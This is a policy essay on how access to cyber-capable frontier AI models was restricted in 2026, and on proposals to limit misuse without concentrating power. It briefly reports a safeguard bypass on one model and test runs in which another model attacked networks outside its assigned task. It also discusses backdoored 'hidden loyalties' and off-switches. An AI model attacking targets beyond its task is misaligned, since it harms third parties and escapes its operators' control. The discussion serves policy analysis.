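On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The first partners, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to the update log on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

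In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and he expected that other models could soon do the same.

Restricting access suits this danger because it gives software makers time to repair their products. Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders fix 2 per cent of the remaining flaws each day. After a head start of 100 days, about 13 per cent of the flaws (0.98^100) remain when attackers get a similar model. If defenders fix only 0.5 per cent a day, about 61 per cent remain. The head start helps much more if the first users can repair widely used software quickly. That is a good reason to begin with companies such as Apple and Microsoft, although doing so gives the most powerful companies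 the most powerful tools first.

In April Anthropic made this choice itself. A small bank or a foreign hospital that it left out had no right to be included.

### The order and the directive

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order creates a category of "covered frontier model" for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may voluntarily work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after lobbying, according to *The US government's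 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026).

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them. Under section 5, the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government.

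Ten days later the Commerce Department used another of those powers, export controls, which normally restrict the goods and technology that people may send abroad. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public three days earlier. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

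The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the US had used export controls in this way. Gartner analysts thought it was the first time any government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

The directive followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told White House officials on 12 June that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, PBS reported. The president agreed that this was a risk, and his team imposed the restrictions the same day. Reporting a security flaw is responsible, and nothing in the account points to a commercial motive. But Amazon was also a Glasswing partner with access to Mythos, so a company Anthropic had favoured could get a hearing at the White House that an ordinary customer could not.

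Anthropic disputed the danger. It said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no developer could release anything. This is Anthropic's own account, and the government's letter gave no details that would let an outsider check it. Anthropic did agree to further guardrails on Fable 5 before the controls ended, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. It may have agreed because the original safeguards were too weak, or because it would have accepted almost any reasonable condition to get its product back.

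Even if the warning had merit, nationality was a poor way to decide who should lose access. The directive excluded a British engineer who defended hospital networks but not an American criminal, who lost access only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by citizenship quickly enough.

### From recall to approval lists

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the decision on 26 June. He concluded that "certain trusted partners" could safely use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (Edwards, 2026). These partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

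Meanwhile, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced on 26 June that it would begin with a small group of partners, "whose participation has been shared with the government". Accounts differ on how much say the government had. PYMNTS reported that the White House had approved the partners, and Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had agreed to approve access one customer at a time. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said publicly that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch about 12 days later.

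| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The Commerce Department barred foreigners; Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to comply |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Selected American organisations | The Commerce Department, in talks with Anthropic |
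| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic, after the Commerce Department lifted its controls |
| 8 July | GPT-5.6 | Cleared for broad release | OpenAI, with the government's agreement |

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had called for. Three days later CNBC, relying on two anonymous sources, reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said that future releases through Glasswing or Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, calling all testing and meetings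 "voluntary" and saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

Quartz (2026) and Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) soon made the same claim, but both took it from CNBC, so they do not corroborate it.

The claim by CNBC's source that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access is doubtful. The order created Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs, and it dealt with trusted partners in a different section. National Law Review noted that Gold Eagle left the process for frontier models unchanged. The source may have confused the two programmes, or officials may have been using Gold Eagle for more than the order described.

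Events in June make the wider claim more credible. The government removed one company's models from the market and then set the conditions for their return. It also persuaded another company to postpone a general release. A developer that received a "voluntary" request in July therefore had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and thought OpenAI had taken note. But a source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic lost its models. The threat therefore cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, though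 it may explain why the company accepted a limit that Sam Altman told his staff was "not our preferred long term model".

"Licensing" is a reasonable name for the result, but a licensing law specifies the standard, who applies it and usually how to appeal. The 2026 arrangement gave officials much of the same control without making any of this public.

The administration finished its framework for covered models in early August and decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who counted as a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although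 companies did not know how to qualify.

Some of this secrecy is defensible, because publishing a test of hacking ability might help developers design a model that scores just below the threshold, and could show attackers what the government fears most. These risks do not justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners.

### Astra and the case for restriction

The security case grew stronger in September. OpenAI announced on the 1st that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. On the 3rd, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations and then to paying customers, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to loosen these limits for some users through Daybreak.

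The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined an early version of Astra on simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, The Next Web reported on 28 September. A supply-chain attack compromises a piece of software or a supplier to reach the people who depend on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's previous model, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs.

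These results support keeping the unfiltered model away from the general public. A person with little skill might give Astra an ordinary task and end up attacking a stranger's network, and someone with bad intentions could presumably get it to do more harm. However, a simulation may be easier to break into than a well-defended company, and the percentages do not measure how often a real attack would succeed.

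Astra's attacks are weaker evidence for relying on a list of trusted users, because the testers had not chosen the targets. An honest partner with the unfiltered model could cause the same harm, and checking a customer's identity would not prevent it. The partner, the developer's own staff and any government agency that used the model would also need to isolate and monitor it.

OpenAI set Astra's limits under its own framework, and the public again saw the developer announce who could use what. If CNBC's source was right, though, officials would have had to agree to the list of partners. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the framework is unpublished.

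### An accord and a task force

On 29 September the administration turned towards self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. They agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises:

1. monitoring of models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
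2. an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
3. outside auditors;
4. an independent committee of the board to review the audits and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasted this light approach with the June order, which set up government scrutiny of models before release.

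Less than a week later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair, and his agency was investigating several AI companies. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

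The Force also asked the president's scientific advisers to study three areas of risk. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published in RedState, a conservative outlet sympathetic to the administration, lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and model control and accountability. These are very close to the 2023 list of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. "Accountability" might cover what a company's leaders or a government may do with a model, but neither this list nor the accord mentions the seizure of power. The charge of omission therefore applies to American policy in late 2026 about as well as it did to the Bletchley Declaration.

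The administration met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027. The auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model from its board, but they would do less to stop a chief executive whom the board supports, because the accord leaves enforcement to the board.

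### Who gained and lost the power to decide

The American executive branch gained the most influence over access. In April it had no visible role in choosing who used Mythos. By July it had recalled a model, approved the first organisations to get it back and influenced a competitor's launch. A few officials made these decisions. Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its models and, within days, was leading talks on wider access to advanced AI on the sidelines of the G7 summit, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Congress had not passed a law specifically to govern such access.

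Developers lost some control over when and to whom they released their strongest models, but they kept control of training and, for the most part, of internal use. The June directive did restrict internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign staff from access, a measure none of the 2023 proposals had discussed. But the company's American executives kept full access, so the directive did not protect against misuse by insiders in general.

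The largest developers may also have gained an advantage over smaller ones. The White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss the framework in August, while companies that weren't invited could not read rules they might later have to meet. Fortune reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Ferguson warned that companies might use safety to lobby for regulations that work as an anti-competitive "moat", which was also a fear about licensing in 2023. A secret voluntary framework can have the same effect if customers and investors prefer developers on good terms with the government.

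Approved users gained a head start in finding and fixing flaws in their own systems, but a government can remove a company from the approved list. A bank that depends on early access to defend its systems has a reason to avoid quarrelling with the officials who grant it. This influence over large companies could matter more than the models' hacking capability, although no one has documented a case of officials using that influence.

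Foreign governments found it harder to get access to restricted models. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but the Commerce directive cancelled it days later. The G7 discussed a scheme for trusted partners, but the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was blocking allies from the strongest models and judging partners by how much they could help America win the AI race. After the controls ended, Anthropic began working with the government to include international partners again. Those governments had learned that Washington could, without notice, cut off tools their own defenders relied on.

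The public lost less access than the dispute might suggest. It was without Fable 5 for about 19 days and waited roughly two weeks for GPT-5.6. Accountability suffered more. In April, Anthropic had explained its policy and named its main partners, so a customer who disliked its choice of partners could criticise the company for it. By August, the government and the developers were making the choice together, and no outsider could tell how.

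In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, described this as a "quiet relocation" of the question from open politics. That is a fair description of the summer, but the decision was not very democratic before June either, when it belonged to a few executives whom voters cannot remove. Someone who worries most about companies could see government involvement as a check on concentrated power. That check would be more convincing if Congress had defined it and courts could review it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process.

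### Control over access is not a seizure of power

None of these events was an AI-enabled coup or an attempt at one. An elected administration used an existing legal power for a stated security purpose and lifted the controls after 18 days. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

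For a list of approved users to lead to a seizure of power, the restricted model would have to be useful against domestic opponents, and those opponents would have to lack anything comparable. The government would have to give access mainly to people loyal to the leader, and their advantage would have to last long enough for them to use it. The courts, Congress and the security services would then have to fail to intervene.

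The evidence on the first step is mixed. A model that finds unknown flaws in every major operating system could help someone spy on journalists or judges. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries, so the government has an offensive use for it. Using it domestically would be a different act, and probably unlawful.

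There is little sign of the second step. The known partners are technology companies, banks and infrastructure operators with different interests, and some compete with each other. The Center for American Progress imagined the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. The published rules would not prevent this, but a month's lead with a better model would probably give a campaign only a modest advantage, because both parties could already use excellent public models. Its other example seems more worrying. A president could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. This would not require extraordinary AI, and the harm could be hard to prove if nobody outside the government knew the standard for approval.

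The advantage also has to last, and Fable 5 was absent too briefly to matter much. Mythos-class models have been restricted for longer. Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations months after the first release. It has since created three access tiers that security teams can apply for, which should widen the group.

On 5 June, a week before the Commerce directive, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some experts connected it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The administration was removing limits on its own use of AI in the same month that it began limiting other people's. Each decision can be defended, but together they weaken the contractual checks on misuse by the government and widen the gap in access to AI between the government and those who might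 resist it.

Gold Eagle is the other programme for preventing attacks that could give the government a new means of carrying them out. To coordinate repairs, the clearinghouse collects reports of flaws that the makers have not yet fixed, which would be very valuable to an intelligence agency. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, helps to advise on the clearinghouse and decides which AI models are covered. National Law Review cited as a safeguard that part of the process runs through Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre that must be objective and free from conflicts of interest. But the Pentagon sponsors the institute, and as of July the administration had not explained what confidentiality rules would protect the reports. No public evidence shows that officials have exploited flaws they received for repair.

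The events of 2026 support the side-effect charge's claim that restricting access concentrates decision-making, but its claim that this leads to uncontrolled political power remains untested. Howard's prediction was only partly right. Companies competed for privileged access, and a safety concern created a small group of gatekeepers. But the main gatekeeper was a government acting without a licensing law, so this happened even without the licensing system Howard opposed.

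### The pull of open models

On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC wrote that the model had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat the American models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called this "concerning" and argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. He had warned in June that America departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

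Kimi K3 arrived 101 days after the launch of Glasswing, close to the lag of about four months that Epoch AI had measured for open models. Counting from Fable 5, the gap was only 38 days. But "largely caught up" may be too generous. Kimi K3 scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's general index in a September comparison reported by SiliconANGLE, while Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 that month. A general score is also a poor guide to the capability that governments wanted to restrict, because a model can match its rivals at writing code and still be much worse at breaking into a network.

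If open models reach Mythos's level of hacking soon, the security benefit of restriction is mostly the head start it gives defenders. In the invented example above, 100 days were enough to repair most flaws at the faster rate but not at the slower one. Chatham House argued that controls on valuable technology will not fully prevent its spread, and that restricting a finished model does not slow the development of the next. Restriction still has some value, because repaired flaws stay repaired after attackers catch up. But a long restriction is harder to justify than a short one unless the restricted model stays well ahead of open models.

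Open models also limit the power of whoever controls the list. A European company that lost Fable 5 in June could run an open Chinese model on its own machines, where neither Washington nor Anthropic could switch it off. Anton Leicht told Axios that Chinese models would be an "attractive back-up" for some applications, but he thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration hesitate.

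This competition could lead the US government to loosen its restrictions or extend them. Sacks concluded that the government should stop restricting American models. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, described the administration's original goal as making American technology indispensable, and customers are less likely to depend on a product that could suddenly become unavailable. Officials who fear cyberattacks could instead conclude that restricting closed models is useless unless the government also restricts open ones. Axios reported in August that Chinese advances and recent attacks had revived the debate about open models. Controlling open models would require action against people who download and run them, and the more a government does this, the closer it gets to the surveillance that critics of licensing feared in 2023.

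## Ways to limit misuse without concentrating control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for keeping dangerous AI scarce and compares advanced computer chips to enriched uranium. It calls this approach nonproliferation, after the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Dan Hendrycks had led the 2023 overview that described both bottom-up and top-down misuse, so he knew that a measure against one could worsen the other.

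Their plan against non-state attackers has three parts. The first is to control chips. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed at their recorded locations. A chip could work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. It might also need regular cryptographic permission to keep running.

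The second part is to protect model weights against terrorists and ideological insiders. The plan does not try to stop the best spy agencies, because that could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. It would also include an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist. The third part is filters and identity checks, with fuller access for customers who can show a legitimate need.

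Hendrycks and colleagues would not license AI developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They prefer to presume a developer partly liable if someone uses its model to cause great harm. This avoids the approval board that Howard feared, but the chip controls create a different gatekeeper. Whoever issues the permissions could switch off a smuggler's machines, and presumably a political opponent's too.

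They also reject a single project with a monopoly on advanced AI. They expect rival states to sabotage any country's attempt at dominance, which may restrain governments from conquering each other but does little to protect citizens from their own government. To protect citizens, they suggest giving each person a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could use or rent out. A government could later stop paying its citizens, but a key would give them something to withhold, as workers can withhold their labour. This is meant to restore the check on governments that comes from needing people's cooperation. They give the idea only a few sentences and do not explain what would stop a government that controls the chips from cancelling the keys.

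### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, replied in April 2025 with *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make pathogens, but objects that restricting access gets harder every year. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The frontier stays expensive, so few developers need watching. But terrorists need only a fixed capability, and its cost falls quickly once somebody has achieved it.

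Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to reproduce, and a small group can afford $100,000. The cost has to fall a thousandfold, or about ten halvings, before the group can reproduce it. This takes about twelve and a half years at one halving every 15 months, the rate that Kapoor and Narayanan cited in 2023 for image classifiers, and two and a half years at one every three months. Toner's own estimate is closer to the faster rate. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. If a developer publishes the weights, the group doesn't have to pay for training at all.

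She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nonproliferation would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner would treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power grid operators could rework their security, and software companies could build the best models into defensive tools. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Better forecasts would let preparations start earlier, and she favours delaying open versions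 of new models to lengthen the buffer.

Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than her title suggests. She took them to want indefinite restrictions, but they wrote that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. They differ more over where the effort should go. Hendrycks and colleagues described chip controls in detail and covered resilience in a few lines, while Toner did roughly the reverse.

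Some of the people who wanted to regulate frontier AI in 2023 were also arguing for adaptation by the following year, including Markus Anderljung, the first author of the main 2023 proposal. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. It proposes adding measures that reduce the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

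Kapoor and Narayanan go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that policymakers should reject nonproliferation. They say it makes society brittle because safety then depends on a few companies keeping their models secure and well behaved. They would rather protect the targets of attacks, and they count competition between developers and open models as part of resilience. They also rank the concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy well above the catastrophes that worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

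Their argument depends on AI being a normal technology that spreads slowly and stays under human control. They concede that if they are wrong about this, open models could make an uncontrollable superintelligence more likely. They also dismiss AI's contribution to bioterrorism too quickly. They call bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk because information about bioweapons is already online, but a model can also correct a novice's mistakes, which a web page can't. They are right that controls on materials and laboratory equipment would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

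By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted some case for short restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and say that AI-assisted hacking poses a real risk to schools, hospitals and small government agencies. They note that programmers have long had free tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can, and that defenders came to rely on them. But they admit that the first internet worms temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that AI might do so again.

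That essay gives three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary and so needs a stronger justification:

1. It acts on harm that people expect, not harm that has happened.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses the normal process of making law.

The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 aimed to prevent attacks, applied to Anthropic and its customers, and relied on executive power. A law requiring laboratories to screen DNA orders could also aim to prevent attacks and apply to companies and their customers, but it would not rely on executive power.

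Stockpiles and software repairs don't restrain a president, but they don't let him decide who may use AI either. Some defences protect against both misuse and seizures of power. Securing the army's networks against hacking, for example, makes it harder for a terrorist to sabotage them and for a company's chief executive to use them to take control of military robots.

Resilience can fail too, and Toner doubts that it would be enough if several dangers arrived within a few years. Programmers can repair some software flaws in days, but a new vaccine takes much longer. Governments have also neglected this work. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the number of people involved, since legislators must fund resilience and agencies must cooperate on it, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

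### Binding the people who hold the models

All of these plans are mainly about outsiders. The coups report by Forethought begins with the insiders, and asks how many independent people can use each dangerous capability. If only one person or group can, the risk of a coup is greatest. If everybody can, so can terrorists. Forethought therefore recommends different degrees of sharing for different capabilities:

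- Strategy and other general intellectual work should usually be open to the public, or at least to staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
- Hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems, and then more widely. Several parties should watch how the first users behave, so that nobody secretly exploits a flaw instead of repairing it.
- The ability to do AI research should be available to employees and auditors, so that they can detect hidden loyalties.
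- Weapons design should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee it.

Setting different rules for different capabilities is a clear way to address the conflict between preventing misuse and preventing concentrated control. It is hard to apply to general-purpose models, though, since the same model may be good at both strategy and hacking. A developer would have to filter out the hacking while leaving the strategy intact, and ensure that its own executives couldn't bypass the filter.

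Forethought wants outsiders to know what a company's internal models can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Where publishing this information would be dangerous, Forethought says the company should still share it with many of its employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from every major party. These disclosures would go well beyond the summaries that California and New York require.

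To look for a hidden loyalty, the auditors would need to see the model's internal workings, the training data, the code and the history of changes to that code. A simpler precaution is to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several places. If someone alters the weights later, the fingerprint will no longer match. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that an insider added during training, so Forethought also wants different human teams to control different stages of development and a test team to try to plant a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing.

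An army general should not be able to command thousands of robots directly. Junior officers could each control a small group, so the general would still need their agreement, or a large group could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The army should buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers should use AI from different developers, because otherwise one developer could plant the same loyalty in everything the army buys. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. Someone planning a coup would want to control the switch, so it needs the same protection as the robots.

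Some of these measures also hinder non-state attackers, while others help them. Security that stops a chief executive from taking an unfiltered copy of a model also makes the model harder to steal, but sharing a capability with auditors and politicians gives a thief more people to target. Forethought hopes that contracts between developers and governments will let each side block the other's most dangerous projects, and considers this relatively practical. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is discouraging evidence, since the government punished the company for insisting on two such contractual limits.

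### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI systems should refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. Such refusals are one of the few safeguards that could stop both a terrorist who asks for a pathogen and a general who asks for help with a coup. But both could get around them, the terrorist by retraining an open model to obey him and the general by pressing the developer to train one that does.

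It is unclear what it means for an AI system to obey the law, because many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, and an AI system's intentions are hard to determine. Hendrycks and colleagues would avoid this problem by training AI systems not to commit acts the law is meant to prevent, whatever the system's state of mind. They would also have AI systems take reasonable care not to harm the public, never lie outright, and, within those limits, be loyal to the people they serve.

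Some steps towards a coup, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty, may be legal, so Forethought wants separate rules against them. It also tentatively suggests a rule that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Such a rule is easier to test than a general duty to obey the law, and human soldiers would then have to deal with any human uprising.

Somebody also has to settle unclear cases. If the AI system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person gains enormous power, because those intentions may not appear in the text. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. People would ignore a supreme court that claimed to command the army, but an AI system trained to defer to the court might obey. If the system interprets the text alone, someone may find a loophole. Forethought has no full solution and recommends testing both the rules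 and the models on a vast number of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

### One national project or several

Forethought advises governments against combining the leading developers into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could protect its models better and would not have to race domestic rivals. But if it were far ahead, nobody else would have the expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties, and any AI systems it used to check itself may have the same loyalties. Without competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models. The army would also depend on a single supplier, whose mistakes or secret instructions would be in every system it supplied.

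Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a national project for a different reason. They expect China to see an American attempt at a monopoly as a threat to its survival and to attack the project's data centres, which satellites could easily find. The two objections call for different remedies, because sharing the project with allies would add people who could resist its director but might not reassure China at all.

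In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with specialists to propose seven features that would make such a project safer. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development. The most important feature for preventing a seizure of power is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block decisions such as training a new model. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause. Anyone who disagreed with the leadership could make an anonymous formal complaint through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it.

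Hastings-Woodhouse also wants urgent warnings to reach leaders quickly. Her precedent is CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. A fast warning would help if a model were escaping control, but not if the person receiving it were responsible for the danger. She was mostly concerned with uncontrolled AI. She does list an internal power grab among the emergencies to plan for, but assigns that planning to a division that deals mainly with foreign adversaries.

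Forethought's conditions for a national project concern its leaders more directly. Legislators, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project, no official should have too much power to act alone, and several organisations should be able to sell access to what it builds. A project that met all these conditions would be much less centralised than the term "national project" suggests.

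Having several AI projects would not prevent every kind of coup. A president might command robots from four suppliers as easily as from one if all four trained them to obey him. More developers also mean more places where a model could be stolen. The case for several projects is strongest when the threat is an AI with a hidden loyalty or a single company's lead, and weakest when it is a leader every supplier must legally obey.

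### One model under three access rules

Suppose a company finishes a model that can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and a rival will publish an equally good open model on day 120. Organisations with access repair 2 per cent of their remaining flaws each day. These numbers and the three access rules are invented to illustrate the trade-offs.

Under the first rule, the company publishes the weights immediately. Under the second, officials and the company secretly choose 50 organisations to receive access, whose software contains 6,000 of the flaws. Under the third, staged access, the same 50 organisations get access first, but the criteria are public, and on day 30 the company admits other qualified organisations whose software contains another 3,000 flaws. Anyone it refuses gets reasons and can appeal to an independent panel. The restriction ends on day 120 unless the legislature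 extends it.

By day 120, about 530 of the first group's flaws (6,000 × 0.98^120) remain under the secret list, along with all 4,000 of the others. Under staged access, about 530 remain from the first group, about 490 from the second (3,000 × 0.98^90), and 1,000 that nobody has worked on. The table also counts flaw-days, each of which is one unrepaired flaw within attackers' reach for one day. Once everybody has such a model, each remaining flaw adds 50 flaw-days on average.

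| | Open weights | Secret list | Staged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws left when attackers first get such a model | 10,000 (day 0) | About 4,500 (day 120) | About 2,000 (day 120) |
| Total exposure in flaw-days | 500,000 | 227,000 | 101,000 |
| Who can refuse access | Nobody | Officials and the company, without giving reasons | The company, subject to appeal, until day 120 |
| Lead over domestic opponents | None in the model itself | 120 days | 30 to 120 days, depending on whether they qualify |

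Open weights protect best against favouritism in who gets access to a model. An opposition party or a newspaper can use the model to check its own systems for security flaws on the day of release, and no official can take the model away. But criminals can start using it the same day, and a hospital with no security staff may never use it. Whoever has the most computing power also keeps that advantage.

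The secret list keeps the model from most criminals for four months and cuts total exposure by more than half. But it leaves small organisations undefended, and an official could secretly exclude a critic. Lawfare argues that an arbitrary review with unknown standards is unlikely to improve safety reliably, and that passing it may depend partly on good relations with the government.

Staged access has the lowest exposure because more defenders use the model during the delay. It would lose this advantage if the larger group leaked the model to attackers on day 30 and nobody noticed, because exposure would rise to about 454,000 flaw-days. Even if the secret list never leaks, staged access is still better on average as long as the chance of such a leak is below about 36 per cent. If each organisation had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the model, the company could admit about 440 of them before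 reaching that threshold. It could admit more if it kept the weights and offered only a monitored service, because it can cancel a stolen password but cannot recall stolen weights.

The appeals panel and the expiry date protect excluded groups only if officials respect them. A president could declare an emergency and ask for an extension, so the legislature, not the executive, should decide whether to grant one. Published criteria also help dishonest applicants, who might set up a security firm just to qualify. But a journalist who is refused can at least compare her case with the rules and with other applicants' cases.

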